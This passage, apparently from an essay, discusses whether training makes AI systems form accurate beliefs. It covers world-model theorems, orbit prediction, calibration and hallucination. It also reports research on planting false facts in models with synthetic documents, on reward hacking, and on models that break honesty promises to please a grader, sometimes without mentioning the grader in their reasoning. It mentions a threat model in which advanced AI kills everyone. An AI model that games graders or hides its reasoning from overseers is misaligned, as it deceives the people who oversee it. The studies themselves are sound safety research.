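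| Subject | Do results correct the habits people use? | Do the habits suit the subject? | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Yes, in practical inferences | Yes, because validity does not depend on subject | Deduction on any subject, with checking for long arguments |
| Mathematics | Yes, for counting and simple sums | Deduction does; everyday ideas of size fail for infinite collections | Calculation and proof, but not the existence of numbers or a unique choice of axioms |
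| Science | Yes, once people design experiments | Often only after people correct them | Theories that observation and experiment can test |
| Ethics | Only for factual beliefs and inferences | Reasoning can reveal inconsistency, but needs moral starting points | Consistency and factual accuracy, but not knowledge of independent moral truths |
| Religion | For historical claims, but not for claims about gods | Doubtful for the habits of looking for hidden agents and causes | Historical enquiry and valid inference, but not supernatural premises |

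## Must a capable artificial agent contain an accurate model of its world?

Results correct a person's habits of reasoning only where her mistakes affect her. In machine learning, engineers decide which mistakes matter by choosing the training objective. They can also specify tasks exactly, which has allowed researchers to prove theorems about what a system must have learned to succeed.

### Natural selection and training

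The training objective corresponds to fitness, and the environment is whatever supplies the problems, such as a collection of text or a simulated world. Variation can come from the system's own answers. In reinforcement learning, a system produces several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, much as fitter members of a population leave more offspring.

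Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this likeness is exact. A trait, in their sense, can be any measurable property of an answer, such as agreeing with the user. Let ω be the factor by which a round of training multiplies an answer's probability, and *s* the amount of the trait in the answer. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The geneticist George Price published the same equation for natural selection in 1970. For example, suppose half of a system's answers agree with the user. If training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and agreement rises from 50% to 55%.

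Training can also produce traits as by-products, even if the grader never rewards them. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect on it. Training had reinforced following hints because it coincided with correct answers.

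Training also differs from natural selection in a way that matters for the by-product argument. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and selection can only act on variants that have existed. Training usually calculates how a small change to each of a network's internal settings would affect the score, then adjusts all the settings together. It can therefore build up a complicated ability without waiting for useful changes to arise by chance.

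Engineers can also test a system on millions of questions, including ones that never mattered to anyone's survival. A forager's mistake about what the stars are does her no harm, but training penalises a system for the same mistake if the question is in its training data. A trained system can be wrong without penalty only on questions that its objective never scores, even indirectly.

Finally, a grader can be fooled, whereas arguing persuasively that a lion is harmless does not make it less dangerous. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the engineers intended. Graders also make honest mistakes. If a grader thinks that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving, training will favour systems that give the same wrong answer.

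### An agent with many goals

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970, is often summarised as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But by the theorem's definition, even a controller that does the same thing in every situation can be a "model". In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved the more informative result that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

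In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals there. The environment has a finite number of states, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can always see which state it is in. In each state it chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximately correct list of these probabilities, which would be enough to predict the likely results of any plan.

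The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in order. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger. The number of stages is the goal's depth, *n*. Some goals can be met in more than one way, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

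Richens and colleagues allow the agent to be imperfect. They assume only a limit, δ, on its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

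### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives a way to find the probabilities by giving the agent goals and observing its choices. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that swings shut afterwards, and each push has a 30% chance of opening it. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times and achieving one of two outcomes, which it must commit to with its first action: the door opens at most *r* times, or more than *r* times.

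If *r* is 0, a capable robot chooses "more than 0", because the door will almost certainly open at least once. If *r* is 9, it chooses "at most 9". The investigator raises *r* by one each time and notes when the choice changes. The best policy is to switch at 3, because the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. If a perfect robot switches at 3, the investigator can infer that each push has between about a 26% and a 36% chance of success. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30, which narrows the range to between about 29.6% and 30.6%. She never has to see the door move, and she can do the same for every other action and outcome. Varying *r* serves the same purpose as varying the price in the bets on rain.

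An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If the true probability is *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.097 at depth 51 and 0.0097 at depth 5,001. Even an agent with high regret must have an accurate model if it stays within that regret at large enough depths. But the agent can be badly wrong about rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the maximum error at depth 51 is about 0.0067, more than six times the probability.

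Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and longer records produced more capable agents. All of them failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about regret. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, although the environment was very small.

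### Agents that look one step ahead

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model. Suppose a robot has to get through either of two doors with a single push. It should choose the left door whether the left and right doors have a 90% and 10% chance of opening, or 51% and 50%. Its choice shows which door is more likely to open, but puts no limit on either probability on its own. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only one step ahead.

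Looking further ahead does not by itself require an agent to have accurate probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes an agent on a row of five squares. A move left or right sometimes fails, leaving the agent in place. From either end, one more move in the same direction takes it back to the middle. If its goal is to reach an end and return to the middle on the very next step, it can keep trying until it reaches an end, so only the last move can ruin the plan. The best policy is to keep moving in whichever direction fails less often, and the agent doesn't need to know how often that direction fails. An agent needs accurate probabilities only if, for some of its goals, a small difference in probability changes the best choice.

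### Chance, hidden facts and memory

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires regret below one half, because the coin-tossing robot could choose between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" with no information about the door. It would still succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate.

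*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret, which suits the agents in the 20-state experiment better. The proof treats predictions as bets. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and an agent bets against it a fraction *w* of the time. Its regret is 0.75*w*, so an agent with 3% regret on this bet bets the wrong way 4% of the time. But if the event had a 51% chance, an agent could bet the wrong way every time with a regret of only about 4%. Low regret is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent predicts correctly when the odds are nearly even than when one outcome is far more likely.

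Nayebi proves that when an agent can't see everything, even perfect betting on an event at even odds need not reveal the event's probability. An investigator can recover that probability by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various chances of winning.

An agent that can't see everything also has to remember what it has seen. Imagine two office buildings with identical entrance halls, where the only lift is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does well in both has to remember something that distinguishes them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between two environments if they call for different actions in the same situation. If the same actions work equally well in both, the theorem doesn't require the agent to tell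 them apart, even if they differ in other ways. A difference in memory also doesn't guarantee that anyone could work out from it how each environment behaves. To guarantee that, Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that test the effects of individual actions, and assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve those goals.

### A model of what?

These theorems support step 1 of the by-product argument more firmly than the evidence from evolution does. If an agent succeeds at goals that closely test a probability, its choices must reflect that probability within a known margin.

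They also give step 3 some support. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of simple goals, but the probabilities it recovers are in principle enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. The agent's behaviour therefore contains information relevant to tasks nobody trained it for. The same was true of the animal that had to name both digits in the world of four states.

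But all these new tasks depend on the same probabilities. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Dalla Riva's separation condition implies the same for perception. Richens and colleagues can conclude that the agent is right about its whole environment only because they assume it is good at goals that test every part of the environment.

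The theorems don't support step 2, because they apply to any agent that succeeds, whatever is inside it. The agent could be a table listing the right action for every goal and situation. An investigator could calculate the door's probability from the table, but the table would contain no general habit of reasoning and would be useless for a goal that wasn't on the list. Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real system could store a complete table for deep goals. That is a good reason to expect something more compact, but a set of shortcuts might be enough, without the true laws of the environment.

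### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed him to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the Sun, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

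They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which gave about 20 billion coordinates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable settings. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

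Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little extra training to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, a computer program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. The program found Newton's law all five times when it was applied to the answers of a simple method that used the true positions, velocities and masses.

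The test was partly unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit round a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other. The network could therefore predict orbits without learning the planets' masses, which it needed to calculate the forces. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference, and the network still did badly. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

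Vafa and colleagues' work on the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn enough about a position to work out which moves are legal. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers retrained some of them to report the whole board, the networks often got the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

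The orbit network is consistent with the theorems. The world model in the theorems is a list of probabilities for what happens next, and the network predicts what happens next extremely well. Newton's law explains *why* it happens, but the theorems don't imply that an agent must know why. Like the frog that only needed to choose a pool for its eggs, the network had only one task. It never had to choose an action, so we can infer little from its success at prediction about what it would get right if it had to steer a spacecraft.

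The experiment is a counterexample to any general form of step 3 of the by-product argument. The network was almost perfectly accurate on the question it was trained on, but this accuracy did not carry over to a closely related question that the objective never scored.

### Kepler's description and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't calculate distances or forces without a good map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network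 to recover from its own small errors.

Even then the network didn't learn Newton's law unless they limited how much of the past it could see. They checked what it had learned by measuring how well they could read various quantities from its internal activity, where a score (R²) of 1 means perfectly:

| Earlier positions the network could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
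| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse reliably, but two positions close together in time give a planet's approximate velocity as well as its location, which is enough to calculate where it will go next under Newton's law.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Selecting networks for accurate prediction alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got Newton's by imposing a restriction, which they chose because they already knew the form of his law.

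Kepler's description is true of a planet orbiting a single sun, but it can't be applied to a new problem such as a rocket firing its engines. Liu and colleagues expect a network that calculates forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations, though they present this as speculation. Their measurements show only that someone who knows what to look for can read the force from the network's activity; the network itself can't write down the law.

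Larger networks and more data may not be enough for a network to learn general laws. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports tests of five types of network on eight kinds of physical process, under 25 sets of conditions. Larger models and more complex training data improved some of the results, but didn't reliably make the networks accurate in unfamiliar conditions. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues for designing systems to look for mechanisms, but leaves open whether scaling up prediction could eventually uncover them too.

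Another possibility is to let the system experiment. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of tests in invented physical worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 could run 16 rounds of experiments in a world where gravity is inversely proportional to distance, not to its square, and it wrote out the correct form of the law. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without explaining that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The comparison doesn't show that experimenting made the difference, because Claude was a newer model and its task was to find a law. But an agent that can choose its own experiments can look for cases where two explanations predict different results, whereas the orbit network saw only the orbits in its training data.

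## Do language models form accurate beliefs that their training did not reward?

The orbit network learned only from the positions of planets. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, and engineers then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such varied training should favour general procedures over shortcuts that work for one kind of question. But the text contains people's mistakes as well as their knowledge, and graders can reward wrong answers.

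### Beliefs and answers

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to read information from these numbers, such as whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a pattern in the activations is a belief:

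- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, the pattern mostly marks true statements as true.
- Coherence: if the pattern gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it gives the statement's negation about 0.3.
- Uniformity: the same pattern does this in geography, chemistry and every other subject.
- Use: the model's answers depend on the pattern.

Coherence alone is too weak a test, because a large network contains many roughly coherent patterns. A pattern that tracked what a consistent flat-Earther would accept could pass. Uniformity matters for step 2 of the by-product argument, because a model that marked truth the same way in every subject would have something general to apply to new questions.

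What a model says depends on how it uses what it represents. It can give a wrong answer because it represents that answer as true. It can also represent the right answer and say something else, like the voters who gave flattering answers until someone paid them for correct ones.

### What predicting text rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving each word its true probability of coming next. But the loss rewards the model for predicting what the writer wrote, even when the writer was wrong.

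Suppose that 60% of the people who write about the ball in the curved tube think it keeps curving, and 40% correctly think it goes straight. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 99% to the correct answer has an average loss of 2.8. A model can reduce its loss further by using context. A physics textbook nearly always gets the answer right and a pupil's homework may not, so the best predictor represents both answers and which writers are likely to give each. Pretraining can therefore reward a model for representing the truth, but it also rewards representing common mistakes.

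Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction alone favours the truth when correct and incorrect text are equally common. The experiment used 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave it 59%. When the errors followed a single false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 49%. Models up to 35 times larger gave similar results on a bigger set of problems.

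The usual measure would have made this preference look much stronger. It compares the correct solution with one incorrect solution, and the same model gave the correct one a higher probability in 87% of these comparisons. But if an error can take ten forms, a model with no overall preference between correct and incorrect solutions gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison.

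Training a model to predict text apparently filters out some errors because they are unpredictable, but many human errors are predictable. The students who thought that a moving object carries a force inside it shared a theory that gives much the same wrong answer every time. However, Krestnikov's models had only the problems to learn from, while a model also trained on text about satellites and billiard balls has other knowledge that conflicts with the students' theory. Krestnikov also found an exception and has no explanation for it. When a consistent false rule affected only the first step of a solution, the correct solution got 56% against it.

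Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them from other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well can be expected to state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model with only pretraining to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The number of facts that appear once helps indicate how many similar facts never appeared, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others.

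Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. No general habit of reasoning could have produced the right date, but a good one could have led the model to decline to answer.

### Why models guess

After pretraining, engineers train a model to give useful answers and measure progress with tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than saying "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing on those 40 raises its average score from 60 to 64 and its average number of errors from 0 to 36.

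Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. If answering should pay only above a credence of *t*, the right penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with credence *p* in its answer then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is zero when *p* equals *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. In the example of 100 questions, guessing would now score 60 + 4 − 108 = −44, while admitting ignorance would still score 60. Bullock and colleagues gave voters a similar incentive when they paid them for admitting that they didn't know.

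The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of this kind in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. A model's score is roughly its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026 the top score was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

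The firm also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis put this guessing rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Together with the overall scores, these rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Users therefore had better reason to believe an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Claude Opus 5.5 got more questions right.

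A well-calibrated model can still have a high guessing rate. When an error loses one point, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever its credence is above 50%, so one that answers whenever it is 60% sure will make many errors and still gain points overall. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

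### Teaching a model to state its confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of rewarding a small open model. They gave it 20,000 questions to answer from a set of paragraphs, and often removed some or all of the paragraphs it needed. One version of the model earned a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. The other earned the same points but also had to state its confidence, and lost the square of the difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). This penalty, the Brier score, is another proper scoring rule.

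If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states that chance honestly, its expected reward is *p*², which rises with the chance of being right. The model therefore gains nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which avoids the penalty but scores 0. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score wouldn't work here. Under that score, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, so it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and score 0.

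They then tested the models on the same kind of question and on six other sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
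| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the model's accuracy on the trained task but hardly improved it on other tasks, where calibration got worse. When the reward included the Brier score, calibration error on the other tasks fell by almost half, although training had never rewarded calibration on them. The model's stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a uniform drop in confidence would not explain. If we pick one right answer and one wrong one, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 54% before training.

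This is good evidence for step 3, because a habit that training rewarded on one kind of question improved the model's judgement on others. The improvement was partial, with calibration error still seven times as high on the other tasks as on the trained one. It also depended on the reward, since the same model, trained on the same questions with right-or-wrong scoring, carried over a worse habit.

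### Implanting a false fact

The guessing experiments concern what a model does when it lacks knowledge. Step 4 also implies that a model will drop false beliefs it already has. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came close to testing this by giving models false beliefs and then trying to persuade the models to drop them.

They chose 24 false facts of four kinds. Some concerned events after the model's pretraining ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned earlier events, and the model had read true accounts of these. A third kind were plausible technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were blatantly false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

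Slocum and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on false claims, using a method they call synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, and nothing in this training penalised the falsehood.

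The false beliefs also affected answers on distantly related topics. One model learned that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than the usual 350 °F. It used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, and the belief changed its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries and its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintaining ovens. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

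The models also usually kept their false beliefs when challenged, except for the least plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a passage that stated the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns of conversation. Some models tried to persuade the second model that the falsehood was true. A model that had only read the falsehood in its instructions would use it in its work but often gave it up when challenged.

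No method of lengthening a model's reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. The team implanted six of the falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and encouraged it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). In one case the model noted that 350 °F is common advice for cakes, compared it with the implanted 450 °F and chose 450 °F. It switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth when the falsehood was blatant, but usually away from it when the falsehood was more plausible.

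### Which falsehoods failed to take hold

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models' activations with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, it mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then searched its activations for any single direction that would separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. This identified most of the false facts, but not the ones about events after pretraining or three of the five about earlier events.

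The difference the probe detected may not be disbelief. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on words of surprise, which the invented documents used more often than ordinary text does.

The models adopted the blatant falsehoods least by every measure. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, that model had no coherent belief about gravity. The lower the probability a model had assigned to a falsehood beforehand, the less it adopted the falsehood, and this prior probability explained around 60% of the variation in most of the tests.

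These failures support the idea that inference protects accuracy, since a false law of gravity conflicts with much of what a model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects. A false baking temperature conflicts with many recipes but little else. Percival relied on the same kind of conflict to expose people's remote falsehoods.

### Did reasoning remove anything?

General reasoning removed very few of the implanted falsehoods, at best sometimes correcting blatant ones that the models did not hold firmly. Larger models, which reason better, held the false beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Slocum and colleagues think future training could teach models to question their own beliefs.

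A person who read 40,000 documents giving 450 °F as the right temperature for cakes would probably believe it, so one could object that the models had excellent evidence for their beliefs. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the blatant falsehoods. The models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked about them directly, but this ability did not protect them while they were learning to predict the text. This counts against step 3, which implies that they should have used the ability during training too.

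Another objection is that training did reward these beliefs, because holding them helped the models predict the documents. That is true of how the models acquired the beliefs, but the models still defended them in argument later, when no reward depended on keeping them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found further evidence that a model can retain a general ability to recognise falsehoods without applying it to a particular one. They used documents to teach 25 models one false fact each, then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the middle layers as the models processed false statements. The words showed up for other falsehoods, but not for the one each model had learned. People may be similar, since someone who is mistaken doesn't usually feel mistaken.

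In their main experiment, they trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a labelled slot before its documents. They then put new false facts in the slot, asked questions about them, and counted how often the model acted on a fact as if it were its own knowledge, without mentioning the slot. The rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs from ordinary document training. Even so, the model learned a general habit from its training questions and applied it to new ones, as steps 2 and 3 require, but the habit was accepting falsehoods.

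Implanting a falsehood can also make a model's unrelated beliefs less accurate. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on documents about companies and other things that had been invented. They measured the probability that a model would complete a sentence by calling something "real" instead of "fictional". This probability rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, although the documents were about neither. The model had apparently become more likely to treat things as real in general, so the shared mechanisms that might have corrected the falsehood spread it instead.

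The damage is partly avoidable. Nutter and colleagues trained a version of the model that had only been pretrained, then added the resulting changes to the finished version. This installed the target beliefs just as firmly but raised Harry Potter's probability only to 25%. They think the usual method interferes with what the model learned in training after pretraining. If so, some of a model's ability to tell fact from fiction comes from that later training and is fairly easy to disturb.

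An implanted belief may pass tests of belief and still not work like a real one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) taught a model that exploiting flaws in tests is acceptable, and the model passed their tests of belief. When it later learned to exploit such flaws, it still became broadly misaligned. Putting the same message in the model's instructions prevented this.

### Answers shaped by the grader

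A model can have accurate beliefs and still give false answers if false answers earn more reward. When a grader rewards honesty, an honest model and one that gives whatever answer scores highest behave identically. Telling them apart requires changing what the grader rewards, or at least what the model believes the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs. The models came from different stages of a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. One copy of each model learned from documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy learned from documents in which these preferences were swapped. The models then faced a programming task that they could complete only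 by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what someone else likes, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, and could then follow it to help them.

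Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, models from later in the training run sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership or an invented European law, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents instead set users, the leadership or the law against one another, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during the run.

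To check the method, the team trained other models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please. The team also applied it to an open OpenAI model that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests. This model's behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader preferences described in the documents, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

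These results come mainly from one training run, and they concern promises and programming, not answers to factual questions. Safety training might also have reduced the effect. But changing a model's belief about the grader while keeping the facts the same can reveal a failure to track the truth that ordinary tests would miss. If the model's answer changes, its honesty on the original test was at least partly a response to the grader.

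A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it is taking a grader into account. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, models from the o3 run mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even when neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

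Højmark and colleagues expect this behaviour to increase with further training, because working out what the grader will reward is a general strategy that earns high scores on many tasks. It is the kind of general habit that step 2 describes, and a model can apply it to any new question. A model using this strategy needs accurate beliefs about the grader on every task, but it needs to answer truthfully only where the grader can recognise and reward the truth.

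## When should a learned system be trusted on questions nobody can check?

In 2022, two writers argued that training will make capable AI systems accurate about the world in general. They were writing about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and both predicted that the same systems would end up with the wrong goals.

### Why reality might correct beliefs but not goals

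Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) It has four premises:

1. Questions about what the world is like, and about how to find out, have a single right answer or a small group of them.
2. A system with a false belief, or a bad way of forming beliefs, makes bad predictions.
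3. Training measures these errors and adjusts whatever produced them, in a way that fits with the rest of what the system has learned.
4. Many different goals are internally consistent, and a system with the wrong goal can still do well on every training example.

Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs. He concludes that once a system's abilities extend far beyond its training, they will extend further than its good behaviour.

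Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* explains why accuracy should spread from training tasks to other questions. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum about apples. Soares argues that nothing similar draws a system towards the goals its makers want, and uses human evolution as an example. People reached the Moon although natural selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering, but they also invented contraception, although selection had favoured reproduction.

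This is close to the by-product argument, with a contrast between beliefs and goals added. Premise 2 limits where it applies. A false belief leads to a bad prediction only if it implies something that somebody measures. Suppose two systems agree on every fact about animals, but one believes that animal pain matters morally and the other believes that it doesn't. No measurement would show either to be wrong, so bad predictions can't correct such beliefs, just as they can't correct goals.

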